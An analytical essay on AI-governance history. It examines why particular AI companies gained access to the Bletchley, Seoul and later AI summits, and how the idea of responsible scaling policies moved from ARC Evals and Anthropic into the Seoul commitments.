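| Anthropic | AI safety | 119.4 (Claude 2) | 155.6 (Claude Opus 4.6) | $1bn–$10bn | $100bn–$1tn |
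| Inflection | Pi, a personal chatbot | No score | No longer a frontier developer | $1bn–$10bn | No recent public figure |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | 106.0 (Phi-2); partner OpenAI 125.8 | 131.0 (Phi-4, December 2024); OpenAI 155.9 | Over $1tn | Over $1tn |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud services | No score; partner Anthropic 119.4 | 123.7 (Nova Pro, December 2024); Anthropic 155.6 | Over $1tn | Over $1tn |
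| Meta | Social media, open-weight models | 113.2 (Llama 2) | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025) | $100bn–$1tn | Over $1tn |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk | No score | 154.3 (Grok 4.20) | No public figure | $100bn–$1tn |
| Mistral | French open-weight models | 117.8 (Mixtral, December 2023) | 135.3 (Mistral Medium 3, May 2025) | Under $1bn | $10bn–$100bn |
| Zhipu | Chinese open-weight models | No score | 146.5 (GLM-5) | $1bn–$10bn | $1bn–$10bn at its January listing |
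| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud services | 112.0 (Qwen-14B) | 147.0 (Qwen 3.5 Plus) | $100bn–$1tn | $100bn–$1tn |
| Tencent | Games and messaging | No score | No score | $100bn–$1tn | $100bn–$1tn |

"No score" means that the company had no models from that period in an edition of Epoch AI's index covering 149 models up to December 2025. Epoch requires results from at least four tests, so a good model can lack a score. The scores for Phi-2 and Qwen-14B also come from that edition, whose figures differ slightly from those in the later edition. Some of the 2026 entries are for models that were already a year old, so they may understate what Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had by then. The index may overstate the capability of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch sees some evidence that their developers optimize more aggressively for the tests.

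Microsoft and Amazon help separate market size from capability as explanations, because their own models were well behind those of their partners. OpenAI was also at Bletchley, so officials did not need Microsoft there to discuss GPT-4. Microsoft's presence therefore fits the market-size explanation better than the capability one. But Microsoft also controlled the data centres that OpenAI used, so a government might regard it as part of the frontier too.

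Tencent is a problem for the market-size explanation, because it was worth far more than Inflection or Mistral but, unlike them, does not appear in the Bletchley testing statement. China was not among the governments behind that statement, and the host's political aims explain Tencent's absence much better than its size does. Similarly, Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba had not, although Alibaba was much bigger and their models had nearly the same score in February 2026. Capability can't easily explain the presence of any Chinese company, because Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023.

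It is harder to explain why xAI was included in the testing statement. The company was a few months old and had not released a model when the summit opened. Its owner, Elon Musk, was famous, and his conversation with Sunak, streamed on X, brought the summit a great deal of publicity. But Musk had warned about AI risk for years, so xAI's inclusion is not clear evidence that the government disregarded firms' attitudes to safety.

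Mistral was tiny in 2023, and its strongest model that year came out after the Bletchley summit. If the host's aims matter most, Mistral should have had a larger role in Paris than at Bletchley, because French ministers wanted a national success. Capability and market size do not predict that change.

Meta is the most useful comparison at the later date. Llama 4 was 22.5 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Meta did not catch up until it released Muse Spark that April. If capability alone determined access, Anthropic should have had more of it than Meta in New Delhi, but the group photograph there suggests no such difference.

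Anthropic's case can't be used to separate the effects of capability and market size in 2026, because both grew so much between the two dates. Its capability score rose by 36 points, and its value rose from billions of dollars to hundreds of billions. Under either explanation, its influence should have grown over the series of summits, so a decline would point to the host's aims instead.

### Why Google DeepMind cannot settle the question

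Google DeepMind's access fits its reputation for safety, its parent's size, the capability of its models and the host's aims, so its presence at Bletchley doesn't count against any of these explanations. The company is based in London, which suited a British host. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 116.7 in December 2023, a little below Claude 2, but no official would have doubted that Google could reach the frontier. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1 in February 2026, almost level with Anthropic's best model.

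Google DeepMind could provide better evidence if its requests differed from those of its parent company, Google. If it had publicly asked for a safeguard that Google opposed, and a summit text had then included that safeguard, market size would be a poor explanation for the inclusion. But any such disagreement would probably have stayed private.

### Anthropic against Inflection

Comparing Anthropic with Inflection comes closer to isolating the effect of a reputation for safety. Both were Californian start-ups that investors valued at a few billion dollars. Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, while Microsoft and Nvidia had backed Inflection. Because of their similar size, any difference in their treatment would have had to come from something else. Both were among the ten industry participants in the Bletchley testing statement, and market size can't explain why either was included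 when much larger technology companies were not.

Anthropic's and Inflection's capabilities are harder to compare. Claude 2 scored 6.4 points below GPT-4 in Epoch's estimates, but the margins of error overlap (115.7 to 125.4 for Claude 2 and 121.4 to 133.4 for GPT-4). Epoch has no score for Inflection. Later in November 2023, Inflection claimed that its newest model was second only to GPT-4, but it was assessing its own product. At most, we can say that British officials could reasonably have seen both companies as close to the frontier.

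Anthropic and Inflection differed most clearly in how they presented themselves. Anthropic said it existed largely to make AI safe, while Inflection offered the public a friendly personal assistant. If a company had needed a reputation for safety to join the testing statement, Inflection should have been missing. Its inclusion suggests that being near the frontier, or being useful to the host in some other way, was enough.

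Anthropic may still have had an advantage that isn't visible in the testing statement. Its chief executive was at the May meeting with Sunak, and Ritchie and colleagues do not mention anyone from Inflection. That difference might reflect Anthropic's reputation, but Inflection had launched its chatbot only that month, so officials may not yet have regarded it as a leading developer.

Inflection is also an imperfect comparison for Anthropic, because its chief executive's reputation may have helped it in some of the same ways that Anthropic's public identity helped Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman had cofounded DeepMind in London, and in September 2023 he published *The Coming Wave*, a book about the need to contain AI and other powerful technologies. British officials had good reasons to know him and to expect him to support a summit on safety.

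In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier, but it still signed the Seoul commitments two months later. Neither its models nor its value can explain this, and it had little left to offer the hosts. It was most likely included because the organisers began with the companies that had been at Bletchley. Signing at Seoul is therefore weaker evidence of why governments wanted a company at a summit than having a place at Bletchley, and this applies to Anthropic as much as to Inflection.

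## Who was invited and consulted at Bletchley and Seoul

Companies' access to the Bletchley summit varied widely. Forty industry organisations attended. Ten were named on the testing statement, and seven had received a government request for their safety policies. The heads of only three had met Rishi Sunak together in May 2023, before he announced the summit. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were in all four groups, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Inflection were in the first three.

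### The Bletchley guest list

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees from the day before the summit opened, contains 27 foreign governments, seven international bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 names from industry. According to *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, an analysis by the technology news site UKTN, 20 of the 40 industry names had their headquarters in the United States. Thirty-four were technology companies, and 18 of these were large, established firms. The other 16 were younger, but most were hardly new. Faculty AI, for example, was founded in 2014.

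This list is long enough to support almost any explanation. The presence of Sony, IBM and Salesforce suggests that size helped, while that of Arm, Graphcore, Darktrace and Faculty suggests that the British host wanted to show off British companies. Anthropic could have been there for its models or for its views on risk. Conjecture and Apollo Research, two small London organisations that work on AI safety, also attended, so attendees did not need a large business or a frontier model. Apple, then one of the most valuable companies in the world, is not on the list. It may have been invited and declined, since the government published the names of attendees, not invitees.

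The list also complicates the complaint, in the campaigners' open letter to Sunak, that the summit was a closed-door event. Mozilla signed the letter, and its foundation attended the summit. The AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, two American groups that focus on the harms AI already causes, also attended. The Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International also signed the letter but are not on the list.

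### Ten names on the testing statement

On the second day, Sunak chaired a much smaller meeting that produced the testing statement. The ten industry names on the statement are the seven companies that had received the policy request, plus Mistral, xAI and Google, which is listed separately from Google DeepMind.

Inflection's presence suggested that a company did not need a reputation for safety to join this group, and the inclusion of Mistral and xAI strongly supports that conclusion. Mistral had released its first model, a small one, only in September, and it was known for making its models freely available rather than for a focus on safety. Market size doesn't explain its inclusion either, because Samsung, Sony and IBM were on the guest list but are not in the statement.

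Mistral's nationality may have contributed to its inclusion in the statement. The UK government said the statement brought together governments and "actors developing AI within their countries". France was one of the governments, and Mistral was the obvious French developer. But Canada, Germany and South Korea were also in the meeting, and their language-model developers Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Naver were on the guest list but are not in the statement. Britain may have wanted to please France as the host of a later summit, though South Korea was due to host one too. Mistral's inclusion therefore remains partly unexplained. Officials may have judged that it would soon be at the frontier, or the French government may have asked for it to be included.

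### xAI and Elon Musk's fame

xAI was even less established than Mistral, but Elon Musk owned it. The Irish News (2023) introduced the company to its readers simply as Musk's new start-up. The same report described how much attention the press was paying to which guests Sunak could attract. Joe Biden was sending his vice president, Kamala Harris, and the leaders of France, Germany and Canada were unlikely to come. Downing Street had to deny that world leaders were snubbing the event.

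A government in that position had good reason to want Musk there. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) called his conversation with Sunak the biggest celebrity draw of a summit that Harris and the UN secretary-general attended. They spoke at Lancaster House, a government building in London, on the evening after the summit closed. Sunak said he felt "privileged and excited" to host Musk, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak chat China, killer robots* (2023). When Musk said that founders need high rewards for the risks they take, Sunak replied that the British tax system supported that.

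Fame is another explanation for access, separate from capability and market size. Musk was famous for Tesla, SpaceX and X, none of which made frontier models, and xAI had almost nothing to sell. This explanation overlaps with the host's aims, because Sunak wanted publicity and investment and Musk could help with both. Musk also agreed with Sunak on a contested point, telling him that the exercise would be "pointless" without China's participation. But they spoke after the governments and companies had settled the testing statement, so the conversation can't have changed the text.

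OpenAI may have benefited from fame too, but Anthropic can't have benefited much, because few people outside the technology industry had heard of its chatbot, Claude, in 2023.

### The seven companies asked for their policies

Before the Bletchley summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to set out their safety policies in nine areas. As of late morning on 27 October, LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023) listed replies from all of them except Inflection. The UK government's page lists all seven replies.

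Donelan's officials probably started from an American list when they chose these companies. On 21 July 2023, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (described in the law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*). The British list is the same except that it names Google DeepMind instead of Google. If the officials did start from the American list, Anthropic's place on both lists counts as only one piece of evidence about why governments wanted it.

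Of the seven companies, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon were among the largest in the world. Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI were far smaller and were included because of their models, their public standing or both. Amazon is the best evidence that market size mattered, because its own models attracted little notice and it did not announce its investment in Anthropic until September, two months after the White House had included it.

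### The meeting of May 2023

On 24 May 2023, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Reuters, *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits*, 2023). The UK government's official record, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists only one other participant, Chloe Smith, who was then in charge of the science and technology department. It lists nobody from Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Ministers may have met those companies on other days, but Sunak chose these three when he wanted a joint statement on AI safety.

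This is the best evidence that Anthropic had more access than its size would predict. Alphabet backed Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed OpenAI, but Anthropic was a young start-up, and far larger companies were absent. The access was more useful because it came early. Sunak announced the summit the following month, so the three chief executives spoke to him while he could still choose its subject, whereas a company that joined in November could at most affect the wording.

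Sunak's meeting is less helpful for telling whether companies were invited for their focus on safety or for their technical capability. All three companies talked about severe risks, and all three were among the few that could plausibly build the most advanced models. Meta's absence fits either explanation, because it had neither a reputation for caution nor a model as good as Anthropic's. Sunak didn't invite a frontier developer that dismissed the risks or a safety organisation with no models, either of which would have made it easier to tell which explanation was right.

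The participants' accounts also leave some doubt about who persuaded whom. Ritchie and colleagues credit the chief executives with arguing that Britain could lead a summit, but the official statement does not mention a summit. It says Sunak thought AI safety would increasingly be an international matter and that Britain was well placed to lead the discussion. Both accounts may be accurate, since Downing Street would naturally credit the prime minister in its own press release. But the claim that the companies gave Sunak the idea has to rest on the later history, not on the statement issued that day.

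The statement also shows that Sunak wanted more from the companies than advice about danger. The chief executives agreed to work closely with the government's taskforce, which did not yet focus mainly on safety, and he hoped for benefits that included better public services. A developer with strong models would have been useful for this work whatever its views on catastrophic risk, so capability is again enough to explain the invitation.

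### Who attended and who signed at Seoul

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 18 industry participants at the May 2024 summit, compared with 40 at Bletchley, and nine academic and civil society organisations, compared with 46. Industry participation fell by just over half, while academic and civil society participation fell by about four-fifths. This gives some support to the idea that developers keep their access when organisers have fewer places to offer, but the advantage was not specific to safety-focused developers, since SK Telecom shared it with Anthropic.

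The list reflects the choice of host. Four of the 18 participants were Korean: LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung and SK Telecom. Of these, only Naver and Samsung had been at Bletchley. Two others were from Abu Dhabi: the technology company G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre that the British had classed as an academic body six months earlier.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, including all nine from the Bletchley testing statement, if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. The other seven were Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese developer Zhipu. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Sunak called it a "world first" for so many leading companies from so many parts of the world to agree to the same terms. He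 evidently wanted a long and varied list. IBM and Samsung each made it more impressive, although neither was close to having the best model in the world.

With more companies on the list, being included was less of a distinction. Thirteen of the 16 signatories have a statement in the press release, and the government gave them roughly equal prominence. The statements express quite different views of what the summits were for, and the hosts welcomed all of them. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic called his employer "a safety-focused organization". Nick Clegg of Meta mentioned Llama 3, the company's latest open model, and argued that wide access to AI was good for innovation. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, was pleased that attention had moved towards disinformation, data security and bias.

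Firms did not have to attend to sign. Inflection and Zhipu signed without appearing on the participants list. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Tencent are on the list but did not sign. These three may have declined to sign, or the hosts may never have asked them.

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit: the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The British government updated a document on its website, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noticed the change.

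### The Chinese companies

Alibaba and Tencent attended Bletchley, as did the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The Irish News reported that Downing Street defended inviting China on the grounds that it was important to have all the world leaders in AI, a reason based on the country's AI capability.

The objections to inviting China were about security. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that the heads of the British and American security services had made an unprecedented joint appearance in 2022 to warn about China's growing technical abilities. Britain and its allies had also blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software. Shortly before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The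 invitation looked inconsistent with this, although Chatham House thought there were reasons for it.

As a compromise, Sunak included China in only part of the summit. China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that on the second day Sunak announced an agreement on testing among "like-minded governments" and AI companies, and that China was not on the list of countries. When reporters asked why he had not invited China to discuss testing, he said it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit.

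As Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reported, China's science ministry said on 3 November that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended the second day's meeting, contradicting the impression that China had stayed away. Britain had not listed him, and he was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. The Chinese ministry would not explain why China had not backed the testing agreement. The public record doesn't settle whether Britain kept China out or China declined to join.

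The statement covered tests for national security risks and paired governments with the developers in their own countries. The Chinese government was outside the agreement, so neither Alibaba nor Tencent had a government to work with under it.

In late 2023, Meta and Alibaba were close in capability and in the same broad band of market value, and neither had a reputation for putting safety first. Yet the testing statement includes Meta and not Alibaba. Capability, size and attitude to risk can hardly explain that, so the decisive difference was almost certainly nationality. Few pairs of companies at Bletchley separate the possible explanations so clearly, and this one favours the view that the host's aims, or at least the politics between governments, shaped which companies were included.

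At Seoul, by contrast, companies made the commitments individually and did not need their governments to join, so Zhipu could sign. Its signature, the only Chinese one, allowed the hosts, Britain and South Korea, to describe the commitments as global. They advertised this in their press release, which mentions China repeatedly and notes that the list represented "the world's two biggest AI powers". Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, contributed a statement about aligning AI systems with human values.

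It is harder to explain why Zhipu was the company that signed, because neither its size nor its safety record gave it an advantage over Alibaba. Zhipu also had not attended Bletchley, while Alibaba and Tencent had, and Tencent attended Seoul as well.

MiniMax and 01.AI raised the number of Chinese signatories to three out of 20. MLex described MiniMax as a developer of chatbots and of models that handle several kinds of media, and 01.AI as a specialist in open-source language models founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive. Alibaba and Tencent did not sign, but both had invested in MiniMax, and Tencent and companies in the Alibaba group had also invested in Zhipu, the third Chinese signatory. DeepSeek did not sign either, although its app had just become famous enough to send Nvidia's share price down sharply. If the organisers had chosen Chinese companies by capability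 or fame in February 2025, DeepSeek would have been their first choice. Which Chinese companies signed probably depended more on the companies' own willingness than on the hosts' preferences.

### Two meetings in September 2026

Two events outside the summit series, six days apart, show how much Anthropic's role could vary with the host even after it had become one of the largest AI companies.

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held a briefing on AI. According to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, the company executives who spoke were Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had no speaker, though each is large, highly capable or both. Hugging Face is not a frontier developer, so companies did not have to build the best models to have a speaker. Being French may have helped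 Delangue, because the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI and did not represent a company, also addressed the council.

Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways of verifying the results, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. The governments' replies followed their existing positions. France called for an international framework, and China for stronger regulation and cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and said international cooperation should focus on sharing good practice. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral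 AI control* quoted a speech in which Bengio said governments should not accept the companies' claim to be "trapped in a race".

The second event was at the White House, where Donald Trump announced a one-page accord on 29 September. In it, developers promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, and Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* noted that it sets no penalties or deadline.

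Mark Zuckerberg of Meta apparently did more than anyone else to produce the accord. According to the news site Semafor, as relayed in NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, and they discussed AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about principles that the main companies could accept, and sent a draft to other executives. Huang helped to bring them on board. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) also credits Zuckerberg with the drafting. These accounts rest on behind-the-scenes reporting, but they describe influence as well as access. If they are right, the accord would probably not have existed in this form without Meta.

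As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic played a smaller part. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". Zuckerberg used the same words. The accord's promise of outside auditors resembles Anthropic's long-standing request for independent evaluators. Zuckerberg may have included it to win Amodei's signature, or because the idea was widely shared by then. However, Anthropic wants governments to require such checks by law, and the accord only mentions that laws might follow.

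Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both companies were bigger than Anthropic and had access, so a missing signature, such as Tencent's at Seoul, may reflect a company's choice rather than its standing with the host.

Anthropic's role changed between 23 and 29 September, although the company had not shrunk and its models had not weakened. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of three company heads to address the Security Council, and then one of six to sign a text that Meta, a rival, had reportedly written. The hosts had different aims. France wanted an international framework, and Amodei was willing to argue for one. Trump wanted companies to regulate themselves and keep building, and Basu described Amodei as by then a "bogeyman" to the president's supporters and the industry's leading advocate of slowing down. The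 White House still wanted Anthropic's signature.

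## Whose ideas entered the Bletchley and Seoul texts

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models whenever it lacked the safeguards they would need. Eight months later, at Seoul, 16 companies made a similar promise, although only three of them had such a policy. Anthropic's example may have led to that promise, in which case a safety-focused company changed what its rivals agreed to do. But Anthropic had taken the idea from a small non-profit, and British officials knew the people who had devised it, so the idea could have reached them without Anthropic.

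### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", according to the copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

In the first five paragraphs, companies undertake to assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how they chose these thresholds, and monitor how close their models are to them. They must also decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, they promise not to develop or deploy the model.

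The other three paragraphs concern accountability and transparency. Companies must assign staff and resources to the commitments and tell the public how they are carrying them out. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit.

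The companies set their own thresholds, which they may define by a model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use it. Governments may advise them, but the commitments give governments no power to reject a threshold, so a company that set its thresholds high enough would never have to stop.

The companies also affirmed eight existing practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. These match, nearly word for word, the eight commitments that the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023. The main addition at Seoul was the system of thresholds, safeguards and conditions for stopping.

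### ARC Evals and Anthropic

ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, devised this system. It was then part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose co-founder, Paul Christiano, had worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, according to Computer Weekly. In December 2023 the team became a separate organisation, METR.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), dated 26 September, sets out the team's proposal and credits Christiano with much of its content and design. Under such a policy, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it could not yet handle safely and which protections it would need. It also explains how it will test for warning signs, how it will respond if a model passes the limits, and how outsiders can check that it follows the policy.

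ARC Evals illustrated this with a hypothetical model that could guide would-be terrorists through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that no user could get this help and that nobody could steal the model. If it couldn't prevent misuse, it would not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would protect the model as well as possible and avoid building others with the same capability until its security improved.

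Holden Karnofsky, who helped ARC Evals with the framing and language, later explained the approach in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The approach requires certain safeguards to be in place if a model has a certain capability. ARC Evals expected this to appeal both to people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and to people who think it is too early to worry, because developers stop only if tests find a danger. This probably helped at Seoul, where a company that doubted the risks could sign and expect never to reach a threshold.

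ARC Evals didn't think voluntary policies would be enough, but hoped they would give governments practice for later regulation. It also suggested an exception that would let a developer continue if its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

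Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy a week before ARC Evals published this explanation. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would either substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs that it could replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate across a list of tasks.

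Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would need security that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to defeat. Before deploying it, Anthropic would need expert testers to find no risk of catastrophe. The company committed to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, whenever it could build models before it could meet the requirements for them.

In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework, and the policy also cites emerging government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amodei told the Bletchley audience that the Alignment Research Center had first suggested such policies. He claimed credit for devising the safety levels, and said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, while one of his co-founders had spent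 half.

Later, in a statement about the Paris summit, Anthropic connected the Seoul commitments with its own policy, which it called "the first policy of its kind". All of this comes from Anthropic itself. Its acknowledgement of ARC Evals is easier to believe than its claims about its own role, because it had no obvious reason to credit another organization.

### From the British request to the Seoul commitments

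Michelle Donelan's request to seven companies in September 2023 covered nine areas of safety, which the UK government later listed alongside the companies' replies. Six of the areas continued the White House commitments: testing models, reporting on them and sharing information, keeping them secure, letting outsiders report vulnerabilities, labelling AI-generated material, and researching risks. The other three were preventing misuse, controlling training data, and "responsible capability scaling", the government's name for the approach that ARC Evals and Anthropic had described.

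The UK government put capability scaling first in its own paper of 27 October. Officials suggested seven practices:

- assess a model's risks before developing and deploying it;
- set "risk thresholds" in advance;
- commit to extra safeguards at each threshold;
- fit the safeguards to each stage of deployment;
- prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready;
- share the results with governments and other companies;
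- hold named people accountable and allow outside checks.

They presented all this as a menu for companies to consider, and did not require any of it.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The table compares the central promise in each document.

| Document | What triggers action | What happens if safeguards are not ready |
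|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | A model reaches a numbered safety level, defined by its dangerous capabilities | Anthropic pauses scaling, delays deployment, or both |
| ARC Evals' proposal, September 2023 | A model's dangerous capabilities pass stated limits | The developer pauses further improvements |
| UK government's paper, October 2023 | A model reaches a risk threshold linked to dangerous capabilities | The developer has prepared to pause development or deployment |
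| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | A model scores "high" or "critical" for risk in any of four areas | OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that still scores "high" after safeguards, or develop one further that still scores "critical" |
| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | A model approaches a "critical capability level" in any of four areas | Google DeepMind holds back deployment or development, or adds other precautions |
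| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A severe risk reaches a threshold that the company has set | The company does not develop or deploy the model, if no safeguard can reduce the risk enough |

The Seoul commitments are closer in wording to the British paper than to Anthropic's policy. British officials and the Seoul signatories both referred to the "residual" risk that remains after safeguards, to risk thresholds, and to consulting governments about where to set them. The officials wanted thresholds specific enough for different observers to agree on whether a model had reached one, and the Seoul text includes a shorter version of this requirement. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, so its officials presumably drew on their earlier work.

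The Seoul commitments are firmer on stopping than the British paper, and closer to what ARC Evals and Anthropic had written. In the paper, officials suggested only that companies prepare to pause. At Seoul, companies committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold.

The idea is much less prominent in the Bletchley texts. The Bletchley Declaration has no thresholds and no promise to pause. Capability scaling appears in the chairs' notes from the first day's discussions, published as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), rather than in the declaration or the testing statement. Donelan chaired the discussion on it. According to her summary, companies were making significant progress, but their policies needed to develop further within "months, not years" and could not replace government standards and regulation.

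Participants in another discussion, on loss of control, thought it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some frontier development while safety research continued, which went further than any company's policy. Neither summary was British government policy or binding on companies.

### How reviewers graded the replies

Two groups compared the companies' replies within days. The larger review came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues checked six of the seven replies against the 42 practices in the British paper. Inflection's reply came too late to be included. Fifteen researchers took part. They gave a company two points for each practice it met, one if it might have met it and none if it failed, and at least two people checked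 each score. They then converted each company's total, out of a maximum of 84, to a percentage.

| Company | Score | Grade | Main weakness, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | No published scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | No published scaling policy |
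| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights and monitoring of misuse |

Anthropic came first partly because the reviewers measured capability scaling, the area in which only Anthropic had published a policy. Seven of the 42 practices concerned capability scaling, so it was worth 14 of the 84 points. Anthropic led Google DeepMind by about six points, and Google DeepMind had fallen furthest behind in that area. Without that section, the two might have tied.

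Anthropic and the officials may both have followed ARC Evals, so the scores don't show that Anthropic wrote the benchmark. Meta's score is better evidence about influence. Companies sent their replies before officials published the paper, and Meta's reply differed most from the paper, so officials evidently had not built it around Meta's preferences. The reviewers linked Meta's low marks to its support for open models, whose developers have less control over how people use them.

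Nate Soares and Matthew Gray read the same six replies for *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI that is smarter than humans. Soares ranked Anthropic's reply first, closely followed by OpenAI's, while Gray rated the two about equal. Both put Google DeepMind next, then Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

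The MIRI reviewers distinguished the safety-focused companies from Microsoft more clearly than the Cambridge review did. Gray noted that Google DeepMind had discussed the danger of a model helping someone build a bioweapon, while Microsoft had not mentioned catastrophes. He described Meta as "fighting the brief at several points". Yet Soares would have given every company an F, and he criticised the government's request for omitting independent risk assessments. Gray added that reviewers learn little from written replies unless a company contests the questions or gives a plainly bad answer, so they also need to look at what companies have done.

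### How much of this was Anthropic's doing

ARC Evals had the idea of responsible scaling first, and Anthropic was the first major company to publish a policy based on it. The British government became interested at almost the same time. ARC Evals' post of 26 September cites a speech by Donelan on responsible scaling alongside Anthropic's announcement, although the team edited the post a month later and may have added the reference then. Donelan's request to the companies, also sent in September, included capability scaling as one of its nine areas. The government either already had the idea or took it up within a few days of Anthropic publishing its policy on 19 September.

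In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" that the British government had advocated the approach, which doesn't suggest that the company had to persuade anyone. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* dates the replies to a letter of 5 October, three weeks before officials published their own paper. Anthropic therefore had a chance to affect the details, but capability scaling was already on the government's list.

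By the time of Bletchley, Anthropic was also not the only company pursuing the general idea. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* said that several companies were "already putting into action" capability scaling. This was generous, as only Anthropic had published a policy, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind were preparing theirs. OpenAI planned to call its version a Risk-Informed Development Policy because, according to its reply, capabilities can rise dramatically without much increase in scale. Donelan's summary of the Bletchley discussion refers to "responsible, risk-informed, capability scaling policies", which combines Anthropic's and OpenAI's names for their policies.

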